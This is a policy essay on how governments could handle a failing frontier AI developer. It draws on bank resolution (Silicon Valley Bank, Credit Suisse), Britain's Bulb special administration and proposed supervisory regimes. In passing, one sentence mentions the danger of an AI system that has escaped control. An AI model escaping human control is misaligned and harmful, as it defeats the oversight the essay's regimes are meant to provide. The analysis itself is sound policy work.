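The American version would keep a failing bank's operating subsidiaries open. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) would take over only the parent company and move the subsidiaries to a new company under FDIC control. The parent's shareholders and unsecured creditors would bear the losses, and the Treasury could approve temporary public funding. Martin Gruenberg, then the FDIC's chair, described this plan in 2024, according to Banking Dive.

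Under such a plan, an AI developer's parent company could close while a subsidiary kept the models running and paid for their compute. The plan would list in advance the contracts and staff the subsidiary needed. Congress would first have to create a new power, because the existing one covers only financial companies.

Bail-in, one of the main tools of bank resolution, would be less useful for an AI developer. In a bail-in, an authority cancels some of a firm's debts or turns them into shares, so that investors bear the losses. If the hypothetical developer had $30 billion of bonds that paid 10 per cent interest, a bail-in would save it $250 million a month, but it would still lose more than $4 billion a month. A developer's largest obligations are future payments for compute, and cancelling those would also end its supply of compute.

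### Silicon Valley Bank and the unused plans

*Too Scared to Use* (Zhang, 2026) argues that bank resolution plans have failed their first serious test. Since 2010, American law has required large financial firms to write "living wills", which explain how they could fail without harming the financial system. The FDIC also gained the power to take over failing financial companies, called orderly liquidation authority. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, officials guaranteed all of its deposits and offered emergency loans to the whole banking system instead of using either tool.

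Zhang gives two reasons. Resolution deals with one firm at a time, so it can't reassure customers of other banks in a general panic. Officials are also reluctant to try an unfamiliar tool when a mistake could cause a recession and influential people are demanding a rescue. When trouble starts, officials often can't tell whether it will stay within one firm.

The FSB was more favourable, saying that the authorities "effectively resolved" Silicon Valley Bank and two other American banks without rescuing their shareholders or unsecured creditors. Zhang's account partly supports this. One option in the plan that Silicon Valley Bank filed in 2022 was a sale of the whole bank. After the bank failed, the FDIC moved its deposits to a temporary bank and then sold much of the business to First Citizens, another American bank. But depositors still needed a rescue, and the failure cost the deposit insurance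 fund an estimated $20 billion. This is good evidence that a plan may not prevent a rescue. It is weaker evidence that planning is useless, because the FSB found that the authorities had relatively little planning information about the three banks and very little time.

### Credit Suisse, where the plan was ready

Credit Suisse is a more difficult case for supporters of resolution planning, because the Swiss authorities had prepared thoroughly. Customers withdrew up to 15 billion Swiss francs a day from the bank in October 2022. By then FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, was working with the bank's crisis management group. FINMA valued the bank twice and drafted the legal orders. On Saturday 18 March 2023, the group's members received near-final documents for resolving the bank the next day.

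The plan would have wiped out the shareholders and converted all the loss-absorbing bonds into new shares. Credit Suisse would have reopened on Monday with capital of about 44 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, which is extremely high for a bank.

On Sunday the government instead supported a takeover by UBS, Switzerland's other global bank. It issued an emergency decree that let the deal proceed without a vote by either bank's shareholders. It agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses after UBS had borne the first 5 billion, and the central bank offered large emergency loans. Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs, while holders of one class of bonds lost about 16 billion. In a liquidation, shareholders would normally have lost everything before those bondholders lost anything.

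The Swiss authorities worried that customers wouldn't trust the recapitalised bank and that heavy losses for bondholders could unsettle markets. According to BusinessLive's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023), the finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, was unwilling to let Switzerland be the first country to experiment with closing a global bank.

Zhang points out that the panic in Switzerland was confined to Credit Suisse, so resolution should have suited the bank. The FSB replies that the plan was ready and gave the authorities a real alternative. FINMA said it would have used the plan if the merger talks had failed. Credit Suisse repaid the government-backed loans and UBS gave up the guarantee that August, so the guarantee cost taxpayers nothing. But Switzerland was left with one bank whose balance sheet was about twice the size of the economy.

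A government facing a developer's failure would probably also be tempted to sell the developer to a hyperscaler over a weekend. The sale might keep the developer's models running, and the buyer would already understand the technology, but fewer independent developers would remain. A prepared alternative could help officials demand better terms, but only if the buyer believed they would use it.

The Swiss case also shows how long cooperation takes to arrange. The resolution would have given new shares to American bondholders, so US securities law was likely to apply. But the crisis management group didn't invite the US Securities and Exchange Commission until November 2022, about four months before the bank collapsed, and the Commission then needed time to approve the terms for joining. The hypothetical developer has only 4.1 months in total.

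Zhang's objections apply somewhat differently to AI. If one neocloud's failure caused the developer's trouble, the problem might be limited enough for a plan to work. In a general AI slump, a plan for one developer wouldn't reassure lenders to the others. Officials would have more time than Swiss officials did in March 2023, but there are too few frontier developers for anyone to gain much experience closing them. Zhang's *The Mike Tyson Theory of Financial Regulation* recommends practising on banks just below the largest size. For AI, officials could practise on a small neocloud or a less advanced developer.

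### Bulb, an energy supplier with a special regime

Resolution is also used outside banking. Britain has a special form of insolvency for energy suppliers, and first used it in November 2021, when Bulb ran out of money. Bulb bought gas and electricity from others and sold them to 1.5 million customers. Wholesale prices had risen far above what the regulator allowed suppliers to charge.

In an ordinary British administration, the administrator works mainly for the creditors, whereas in a special administration the main objective is to keep customers supplied at the lowest practicable cost. If an energy supplier fails, the regulator, Ofgem, normally moves its customers to a competitor, but the government thought Bulb was too large for that.

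The authorities had divided the decisions in advance. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Bulb Energy* (2023), Ofgem, the business department and the Treasury published an agreement on their roles in 2017. They tested it against several scenarios between 2018 and 2020, and wrote a handbook. When Bulb failed, the roles were as follows:

- The business secretary consented to the special administration and agreed to fund it, with the Treasury's approval.
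- Ofgem chose the administrators and applied to the High Court, which appointed three people from the advisory firm Teneo.
- The administrators ran Bulb from day to day and answered to the court.
- The business department chaired a board that monitored them and reviewed their requests for money. Ofgem attended as an observer and continued to regulate Bulb.

Bulb nearly lost its main energy supplier. On 18 November, six days before the administration began, the investment bank Macquarie told Bulb that it could not keep selling it energy on credit if Bulb became insolvent. Macquarie would also have to cancel contracts that fixed the price of much of Bulb's energy for the next few weeks. Over the following weekend, Macquarie agreed to continue if the government guaranteed payment. The government provided a letter of credit for £510 million, and Macquarie kept supplying Bulb. A compute provider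 might keep supplying an AI developer under a similar guarantee, which would cost the government nothing as long as the developer paid its bills.

Bulb's service continued throughout. Most of its staff stayed, although the monitoring board later worried about resignations. The National Audit Office found no disconnections in Bulb's operational reports, and the consumer charity Citizens Advice saw no significant change in complaints.

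Selling Bulb was much harder. The administrators' advisers contacted 77 possible buyers and investors but received only one final bid, from the competitor Octopus Energy. In December 2022, after 13 months, the customers moved to a new company owned by Octopus. The government supported the sale with another £1.22 billion and agreed to pay for the customers' energy until the end of March.

In January 2023 the administrators expected the Bulb rescue to cost taxpayers £3.02 billion before repayments. Octopus later repaid most of the money. In 2024 the energy department's top official expected the government to recover more than 99 per cent of what it was owed, Utility Week reported. NotLtd's *Octopus Energy to Repay £3bn Taxpayer Support for Bulb Rescue* puts the forecast shortfall at about £6.1 million, though the final figure was not due until 2025. Sky News' *Octopus Energy sparks £1.5bn profit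 for UK from Bulb rescue* (2024) reports a profit instead, but that figure seems to cover only part of the support.

The government was also lucky that energy prices fell. Ofgem had advised it to buy some of Bulb's energy in advance to limit the risk of price rises, but the Treasury preferred to buy most of it a day ahead, which saved about £241 million. The handbook explained how to start a special administration, but not how the administrator should buy energy. A plan for an AI developer would have the same gap if it named an administrator but didn't say which compute to keep or how much to pay for it.

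Bulb's case is good evidence that a regime prepared in advance can keep a service running, but an AI developer would be harder to handle. Gas is the same from any supplier, whereas a hospital that changes AI models has to test the new one. Bulb operated mainly in one country and owned nothing as dangerous as a powerful model. It was also much smaller. The £1.14 billion of government cash it drew over 13 months would cover the hypothetical developer's losses for about ten days.

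### What officials would need to know beforehand

The shared file described earlier would show officials when the developer's money would run out and which suppliers it relied on. To manage its failure, they would also need:

- **The cost of a minimum service.** This is what it costs each month to run the models that customers depend on, and to monitor them, without new research. The hypothetical developer could do this for about $4.3 billion, if a third of its compute were enough.
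- **The contracts behind that service.** Officials need to know who owns the machines, which lenders have claims on them, and whether a bankrupt supplier could reject the contract.
- **Essential staff.** The plan should name the security and safety teams and set aside money to keep them for several months.
- **Critical users.** For each hospital, bank or public service that can't switch quickly, officials need a tested estimate of how long switching would take.
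- **Custody of the weights.** The plan should list every copy, who can move or delete it, and who would guard it if the company closed.
- **Possible buyers.** Officials should know which buyers could run and protect the models, which ones the law might exclude, and how long each approval would take.
- **Who decides.** Somebody needs the authority to start the process, spend public money and take a model offline, and each of those people needs a deputy.

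Much of this would be hard to assemble during a crisis. Months of preparation allowed FINMA to cut the time it needed to carry out a resolution of Credit Suisse to five days. For an AI developer, the cost of a minimum service may be the hardest figure to obtain. Anthropic, for example, pools its compute, so its engineers would first have to work out which machines the models and their monitoring need. They could check by switching the rest off for an hour.

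## How could responsibility be divided, and what are the objections to each way?

A government that wanted someone to be responsible for overseeing a whole frontier developer could choose among at least five arrangements. It could leave each authority with its current responsibilities and require companies to disclose more. It could name a lead supervisor to chair a college of supervisors, or create a single supervisor for the whole firm. It could set up a council that monitors the sector and directs its member authorities. Or it could rely on bankruptcy courts and investors, which is roughly the current approach in American law.

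The answers in the table are mostly reasoned from banking, because the published proposals cover only parts of the problem.

| Arrangement | Who has the whole-firm view | Who can act on suppliers | Who decides in a crisis | New law needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate authorities with better disclosure | Nobody has the duty, though officials could combine the disclosures | Each supplier's existing regulator | Each authority within its own powers | Reporting duties for private developers and neoclouds |
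| Lead supervisor with a college | The lead supervisor | College members, within their own powers | The lead supervisor, if members can't agree by a deadline | A named lead, a duty to share information and a way to settle disputes |
| One supervisor for the whole firm | That supervisor | Nobody new, unless the law also covers suppliers | The supervisor, except over bankruptcy and public money | An agency with both safety and financial powers |
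| Sector council | The council's staff, if members must send them data | Members, on the council's orders | The council | Power to direct other agencies and demand data from AI companies |
| No special regime | The developer's board | Lenders and courts | The board, then a bankruptcy judge | None |

Two invented cases help compare them. In one, a neocloud fails while the developer is financially sound. As in earlier examples, the neocloud supplies 30 per cent of the developer's compute and is $300 million a month short of what it owes its lenders. Losing the machines would cost the developer $1.4 billion a month in more expensive replacements and lost sales. The developer could pay the neocloud's whole shortfall and still be $1.1 billion a month better off than if it lost the machines, so the main task is to get the developer and the lenders talking before anyone switches the machines off.

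In the other case, the developer itself is in trouble. It has $18 billion in cash, loses $4.4 billion a month, and wants to release a new model three months before its safety tests finish.

### Separate authorities with better disclosure

Better disclosure would change the least. Lee (2026), in *What Regulators Should Do About The AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop*, wants the SEC to make cloud companies report how much of their cloud revenue comes from firms in which they hold shares, debt or convertible securities. Lee, a doctoral researcher in sociology, thinks the SEC could require this by changing its own rules. Lee's example is Microsoft's $13 billion commitment to OpenAI, much of which reportedly took the form of credits for Microsoft's cloud.

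Suppose a cloud company reported that $30 billion of its $100 billion in cloud revenue came from such firms. Investors would know how much it relied on them, but not how much of the $30 billion was circular, because a developer may pay its cloud bill from its own sales. Lee also wants independent experts to check the demand for compute before the government subsidises AI infrastructure. Lee's is the only published proposal considered here that deals with both compute and funding.

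Officials already publish some useful totals. The Federal Reserve found in November that debt, guarantees and leases yet to begin on AI infrastructure could exceed $3 trillion (Schroeder, 2026, *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*). The Fed said these arrangements might let the largest firms absorb losses in a downturn, or might leave them much more exposed than their balance sheets suggest. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that complex financing could make it harder for investors to identify who would bear the losses (EconoTimes, 2026, *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion*).

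The SEC seems to be moving in the opposite direction from Lee's proposal. According to Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, it signalled this summer that it would in effect exempt some data-centre debt from key requirements.

Disclosure could work quite well in the neocloud case. If the neocloud had to announce a missed payment within a day, the developer would hear in time to offer the $300 million. But nobody would be responsible for bringing the lenders together, and one impatient lender might seize its chips first.

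Disclosure would help less with the early release. A safety regulator that could read the developer's cash forecast would understand why managers wanted to cut the tests short. But publishing the forecast could prompt suppliers to demand deposits, so developers should give it to regulators in confidence. Private developers would probably do so only if a law required it.

### A lead supervisor and a college

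A lead supervisor would maintain the shared file described earlier, call meetings and be publicly responsible for noticing trouble, while the other authorities would keep their own powers. The law would have to name the lead, because BCCI's college had no member responsible for the whole group. The law should also set a rule for disagreements. For example, the lead's decision could stand if the college had not agreed within five days.

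None of the published proposals describes this arrangement in full. The case for it rests on banking, where colleges have had mixed results.

A college would work best in the neocloud case. A bank supervisor who learned of the missed payment would have to tell the lead within a day, and the lead could invite the developer and the lenders to a meeting the next morning. It couldn't force the lenders to accept an offer. But the developer would have up to $1.1 billion a month to improve its offer, so most lenders would have good reason to attend.

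If the developer wanted to release its model early, the safety member of the college would decide whether the tests were adequate. The financial members would tell the safety member what a delay would cost and how long the developer's cash would last.

Choosing the lead agency would be difficult. A safety regulator would know the models but might have nobody who could interpret a loan agreement. A financial authority would have many people who could, but they might see safety tests mainly as an expense. The United States has no obvious candidate. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, points out that CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, cannot require developers to report incidents, and that the government shifted CAISI's work towards standards and innovation in 2025.

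### One supervisor for the whole firm

The entity-based regulation that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose could provide the legal basis for a single supervisor. Their sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. They describe a range of possible duties without committing to any, from publishing information about risks, to appointing a chief risk officer, to inspections as intensive as those at nuclear power plants. Their paper does not cover suppliers, funding or whether a developer can pay its bills.

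The spending test would also let a failing developer escape the law. If it spent $5 billion in 2026 and stopped all research at the start of 2027, the law would no longer cover it in 2028, though it might still own a dangerous model. Legislators could fix this by keeping the developer covered for as long as it held the model.

Developers might also try to avoid the threshold by splitting their research among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have methods for treating related companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that the split would be obvious. Those methods would not cover an independent neocloud, because the developer doesn't control it.

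Dedicated continuous supervision builds on Wills's proposal. A permanent team would follow each developer through frequent reports and meetings, as the Federal Reserve's teams do at the largest American banks. Its supporters concentrate on evidence about model safety, such as test results and records of what models do. They use finance as an example of good supervision but don't propose that the team check the developer's cash or compute contracts.

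A team that read those contracts could prevent much of the trouble in the neocloud case. It might see months ahead that 30 per cent of the developer's compute depended on one indebted company, and tell the developer to arrange a back-up. But once the neocloud failed, the supervisor would have no authority over its lenders.

A single supervisor could respond quickly to the early release because it would already know the developer's test results and cash position. But if it accepted weaker tests to keep the developer solvent, outsiders might never learn of it. The supervisor could reduce that risk by leaving the decision to officials who had no responsibility for the developer's finances and requiring them to publish their reasons.

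### A council that watches the sector

Even a supervisor with a complete view of one firm can miss a shortage that affects several. Suppose three developers rent 600, 300 and 200 megawatts from the same neocloud, and other providers have 700 megawatts to spare. Each developer could truthfully tell its supervisor that it could replace its capacity if the neocloud failed. But all three would need replacements at once, for a total of 1,100 megawatts, and would be 400 short.

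Lee warns that trouble at Microsoft would cut off OpenAI's compute, and wants the US Financial Stability Oversight Council to run stress tests that would reveal problems like this. The warning overstates the dependence, since OpenAI now rents from Amazon and Oracle too, but a stress test could measure how much compute OpenAI would lose.

The Council has not announced such a test. Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) carries the official summary of the Council's September meeting. The summary describes the financial system as resilient and doesn't mention an AI stress test. The Council had discussed AI's financial impact in July, according to Newsroom America. To run a stress test, the Council would have to rely on developers and cloud companies to volunteer their data, and it couldn't order its members to act on the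 results.

President Trump's Super Intelligence Force is the closest thing to a council for AI. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks, including risks to financial services. It can make recommendations to the president. Its head, the intelligence director Jay Clayton, is considering whether to require developers to report incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

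The incidents are hacks and security failures, and the reports don't mention missed loan payments. The Force does have one useful connection to finance, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is a member (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

Mehta has designed a more detailed system based on bank regulation after 2008. It has two layers:

- **Early warning.** Developers and outside testers would report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to a government coordinator, who would pass them to expert groups with plans for responding.
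- **Safety buffers.** Riskier models would face stricter controls, much as banks with riskier loans need more capital.

One of Mehta's measures of risk multiplies the computing power used to train a model by two scores between 0 and 1, one for how freely the model can act and one for how widely people and other systems rely on it. If two models had the same training compute and the same score for freedom to act, but one scored 0.5 for reliance and the other 0.1, the first would count as five times as risky.

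Mehta also counts the hours that experts spend trying to break a model's safeguards, and gives more weight to independent testers with better access. Under the paper's illustrative weights, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts as much as five hours through its public interface. A developer that cut this testing to save money would face tighter controls, such as network isolation or extra audits.

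The system treats compute as a source of risk. The coordinator would look for developers that share a cloud provider, and the strictest tier would include major compute providers. The system doesn't cover funding, and its buffers don't require anyone to hold cash. Mehta notes that AI has no lender of last resort, but only to argue that no central bank could undo the damage from an AI system that had escaped control.

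Mehta's system would at first cover only models that developers use internally, so the early public release would be outside its scope. The coordinator might still have relevant test results, because developers usually use a new model themselves before they sell it. In the neocloud case, the coordinator would know which developers shared the supplier but not that the supplier had missed a payment.

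A council with power over its members could order bank supervisors to question the neocloud's lenders and make one of its members call them together. But if a developer wanted to release a model early, a council led by a finance minister might use that power to order the safety regulator to allow it. The law should therefore give the council no power over decisions to hold back a dangerous model.

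### No special regime

Supporters of ordinary bankruptcy can point to the neocloud case. A sound developer would have the money and a strong incentive to rescue its supplier, so officials might not need to act. This would require the developer to find out in time and the lenders to agree among themselves.

The House Democrats' resolution, which favours ordinary bankruptcy for insolvent AI firms, comes closest to proposing this arrangement. According to Common Dreams, it also objects that major AI firms' costs and revenues are not public. This lack of public information is a serious problem for anyone who relies on investors to discipline the firms.

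Investors may also care more about sales than safety. Mehta argues that AI lacks a market in which business partners constantly reassess the risk that a developer poses. Investors in Anthropic have been able to do something similar since its shares began trading in November, but a developer's share price might well rise on news of an early release.

Senator Josh Hawley proposes using liability to discourage harmful releases. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, his bill would make companies liable for harm caused by AI agents that they design recklessly. It would also let prosecutors charge companies that know their agents can commit crimes and fail to create reasonable safeguards. Hawley had not introduced the bill when he described it on 30 September.

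Liability would deter a developer least when it was short of cash. If it released a model early and caused $100 billion of damage, it could pay at most what it owned. Managers who expected the company to fail within four months would have little more to lose, unless they faced prosecution themselves. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could refuse to cover an untested model, but they have very little loss history to base prices on.

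Without a special regime, the American developer's board would decide when to release the model. In June the president set up a voluntary process for the government to examine frontier models before they become public, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). A developer short of cash could decline to take part, though the EU could still restrict sales in Europe.

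### Who should prevail when safety and money conflict?

The safety regulator should make the final decision on releasing a model, and the developer's cash position supports this. Suppose the new model would bring in an extra $1.5 billion a month. If the developer released it today, its monthly loss would fall to $2.9 billion and its cash would last 6.2 months. If it waited three months for the tests, its cash would last 4.7 months. Both figures ignore the $2 billion deposit that one supplier could demand. Releasing early would gain about a month and a half, which wouldn't save the company unless investors provided more money in that time.

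If the model brought in an extra $4.5 billion a month, the developer would stop losing money once it was released, so it could afford to finish the tests first. After waiting three months, the developer would have $4.8 billion left, or $2.8 billion after paying the deposit. In this example, the delay would put the developer out of business only if its cash ran out before the tests ended.

A supplier or investor could also make up for a delay by lending the developer the revenue it lost, which would be $4.5 billion in the $1.5 billion example. But a loan would not reverse the release of a model that criminals had already used to attack hospitals. For a serious accident that would do $500 billion of damage, waiting would be worthwhile if the tests reduced the probability of the accident by more than 0.9 percentage points. Nobody can measure that probability precisely, so the regulator would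 have to use its judgement.

The strongest argument against giving a regulator the last word is that it might keep asking for more tests, because it isn't responsible for the developer's survival. It would get the blame for an accident but probably not for a bankruptcy. The law could limit this by requiring written reasons, putting an expiry date on each order, and giving the developer a quick appeal. The regulator should also know how long the developer's money will last, so that testers can do the most important tests first.

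A financial authority should be able to warn the safety regulator that a bankrupt developer may stop guarding or monitoring its models. But paying directly for that work would be a better response than allowing a release that the tests didn't support. The safety regulator should also be able to block cost cuts that would remove essential monitoring.

### Guarantees, capture, staff and smaller rivals

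Supervision could lead investors to expect a public rescue if a developer failed. That expectation would probably be strongest under a single supervisor, because its officials would look responsible for the failure. The law could state that supervision gives nobody a claim on public money. Townhall quotes Senator Sanders telling AI companies, "You won't be bailed out — period."

Without a special regime, investors could still expect a rescue, because they could read other government help as a sign that one would come later. In November the Senate passed a bill that would support the industry's energy policies and the building of data centres. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer call it a covert bailout, although it doesn't promise to rescue anyone.

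Capture can occur when officials who work closely with one developer start to share its views or hope for a job there. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that Bessent told Congress in September that large labs must not have "regulatory capture", because it would stop innovation. Wills suggests moving supervisors between companies at least every five years and making them wait several years before joining a firm they oversaw. Mehta also proposes disclosing private meetings between officials and companies.

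Few employers need people who understand frontier models, so a long ban on joining them would put off many applicants. A college of authorities offers another protection, because a developer would have to win over several of them. But the authorities could blame each other when something went wrong.

Mehta raises the opposite danger, that a government could use safety reports to punish companies it disliked. A whole-firm view would make this easier, because officials who knew when a developer would run short of cash would know when it was least able to resist them. Mehta recommends legal limits on how officials use the information, court review, and an expiry date, so that the regime would lapse unless legislators renewed it.

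One objection is that skilled staff are in short supply. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American bank groups. A team of 20 for each of five AI developers would require 100 people. If each person cost $300,000 a year, the annual total would be $30 million, more than three times the Financial Stability Oversight Council's entire 2027 budget of $9.3 million.

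The developers could easily pay for this oversight through fees. Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI about $30 million every seven hours once the full contract rate applies. Finding staff would be harder because the developers are trying to hire the same people. A college of supervisors could borrow loan examiners from bank supervisors, but a new single agency would have to recruit both loan examiners and technical experts.

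A fixed compliance cost would burden smaller developers more. If compliance cost every developer $50 million a year, it would take 0.1 per cent of revenue from a company with $50 billion in sales and 10 per cent from one with $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold would exempt most small companies. Mehta proposes stricter duties for larger developers and simpler rules that would let start-ups experiment.

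Small developers might still pay indirectly. A neocloud required by law to hold three months of running costs in cash would probably raise rents for all its customers. Regulators could apply that rule only to capacity that frontier developers rely on, though they might find that capacity hard to separate from the rest.

### Developers and suppliers in different countries

Suppose an American developer rents a data centre in Ireland from a neocloud that borrowed from a Japanese bank, and British hospitals use the developer's model. The natural division would make an American authority responsible for the developer as a whole, Irish authorities for the data centre, Japanese supervisors for the bank, and British regulators for the hospitals. Home and host supervisors divide responsibility for international banks in a broadly similar way. However, no American authority is responsible for overseeing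 an AI developer as a whole.

If the neocloud failed, the countries might disagree about who should lose service. Suppose the developer lost 30 per cent of the compute that serves its customers, and American customers had been using half of it. If the developer shared the cut equally, every customer would lose 30 per cent. If American officials persuaded it to protect all American customers, customers elsewhere would lose 60 per cent. The authorities could agree in advance to protect hospitals and emergency services in every country before anyone else.

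They might also disagree about the early release. EU officials could keep the model off the European market, but the developer could sell it elsewhere, and a hacker abroad could use it against a European hospital. If Europe would have provided a quarter of the extra $1.5 billion a month, the ban would cost the developer $375 million a month, which may not be enough to make it wait.

Mehta proposes following the model of the Basel Committee, which sets common banking standards that national supervisors then apply. AI authorities would use the same reporting form and accept each other's work. Mehta thinks an agreement among the United States, the EU and a third major jurisdiction would do much to stop developers moving to wherever the rules were weakest. The comparison is optimistic in one respect, because the Basel Committee's members were already supervising banks, whereas the American agencies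 in Mehta's plan would have to start with voluntary reports.

A single international supervisor could avoid some of these disputes. The European Central Bank directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, but those countries already shared a currency and a central bank. The United States and China are much less integrated. Yeni Şafak reports that Bessent accused Chinese developers of stealing from American models and wants to keep advanced chips from other countries. He would be unlikely to agree to give China a file showing where an American developer keeps its models and when it will run out of money.

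A college would therefore probably start with allied countries that host the developers' data centres. A developer could still rent compute outside that group, so its home authority should require it to report every large compute contract, wherever the supplier is.
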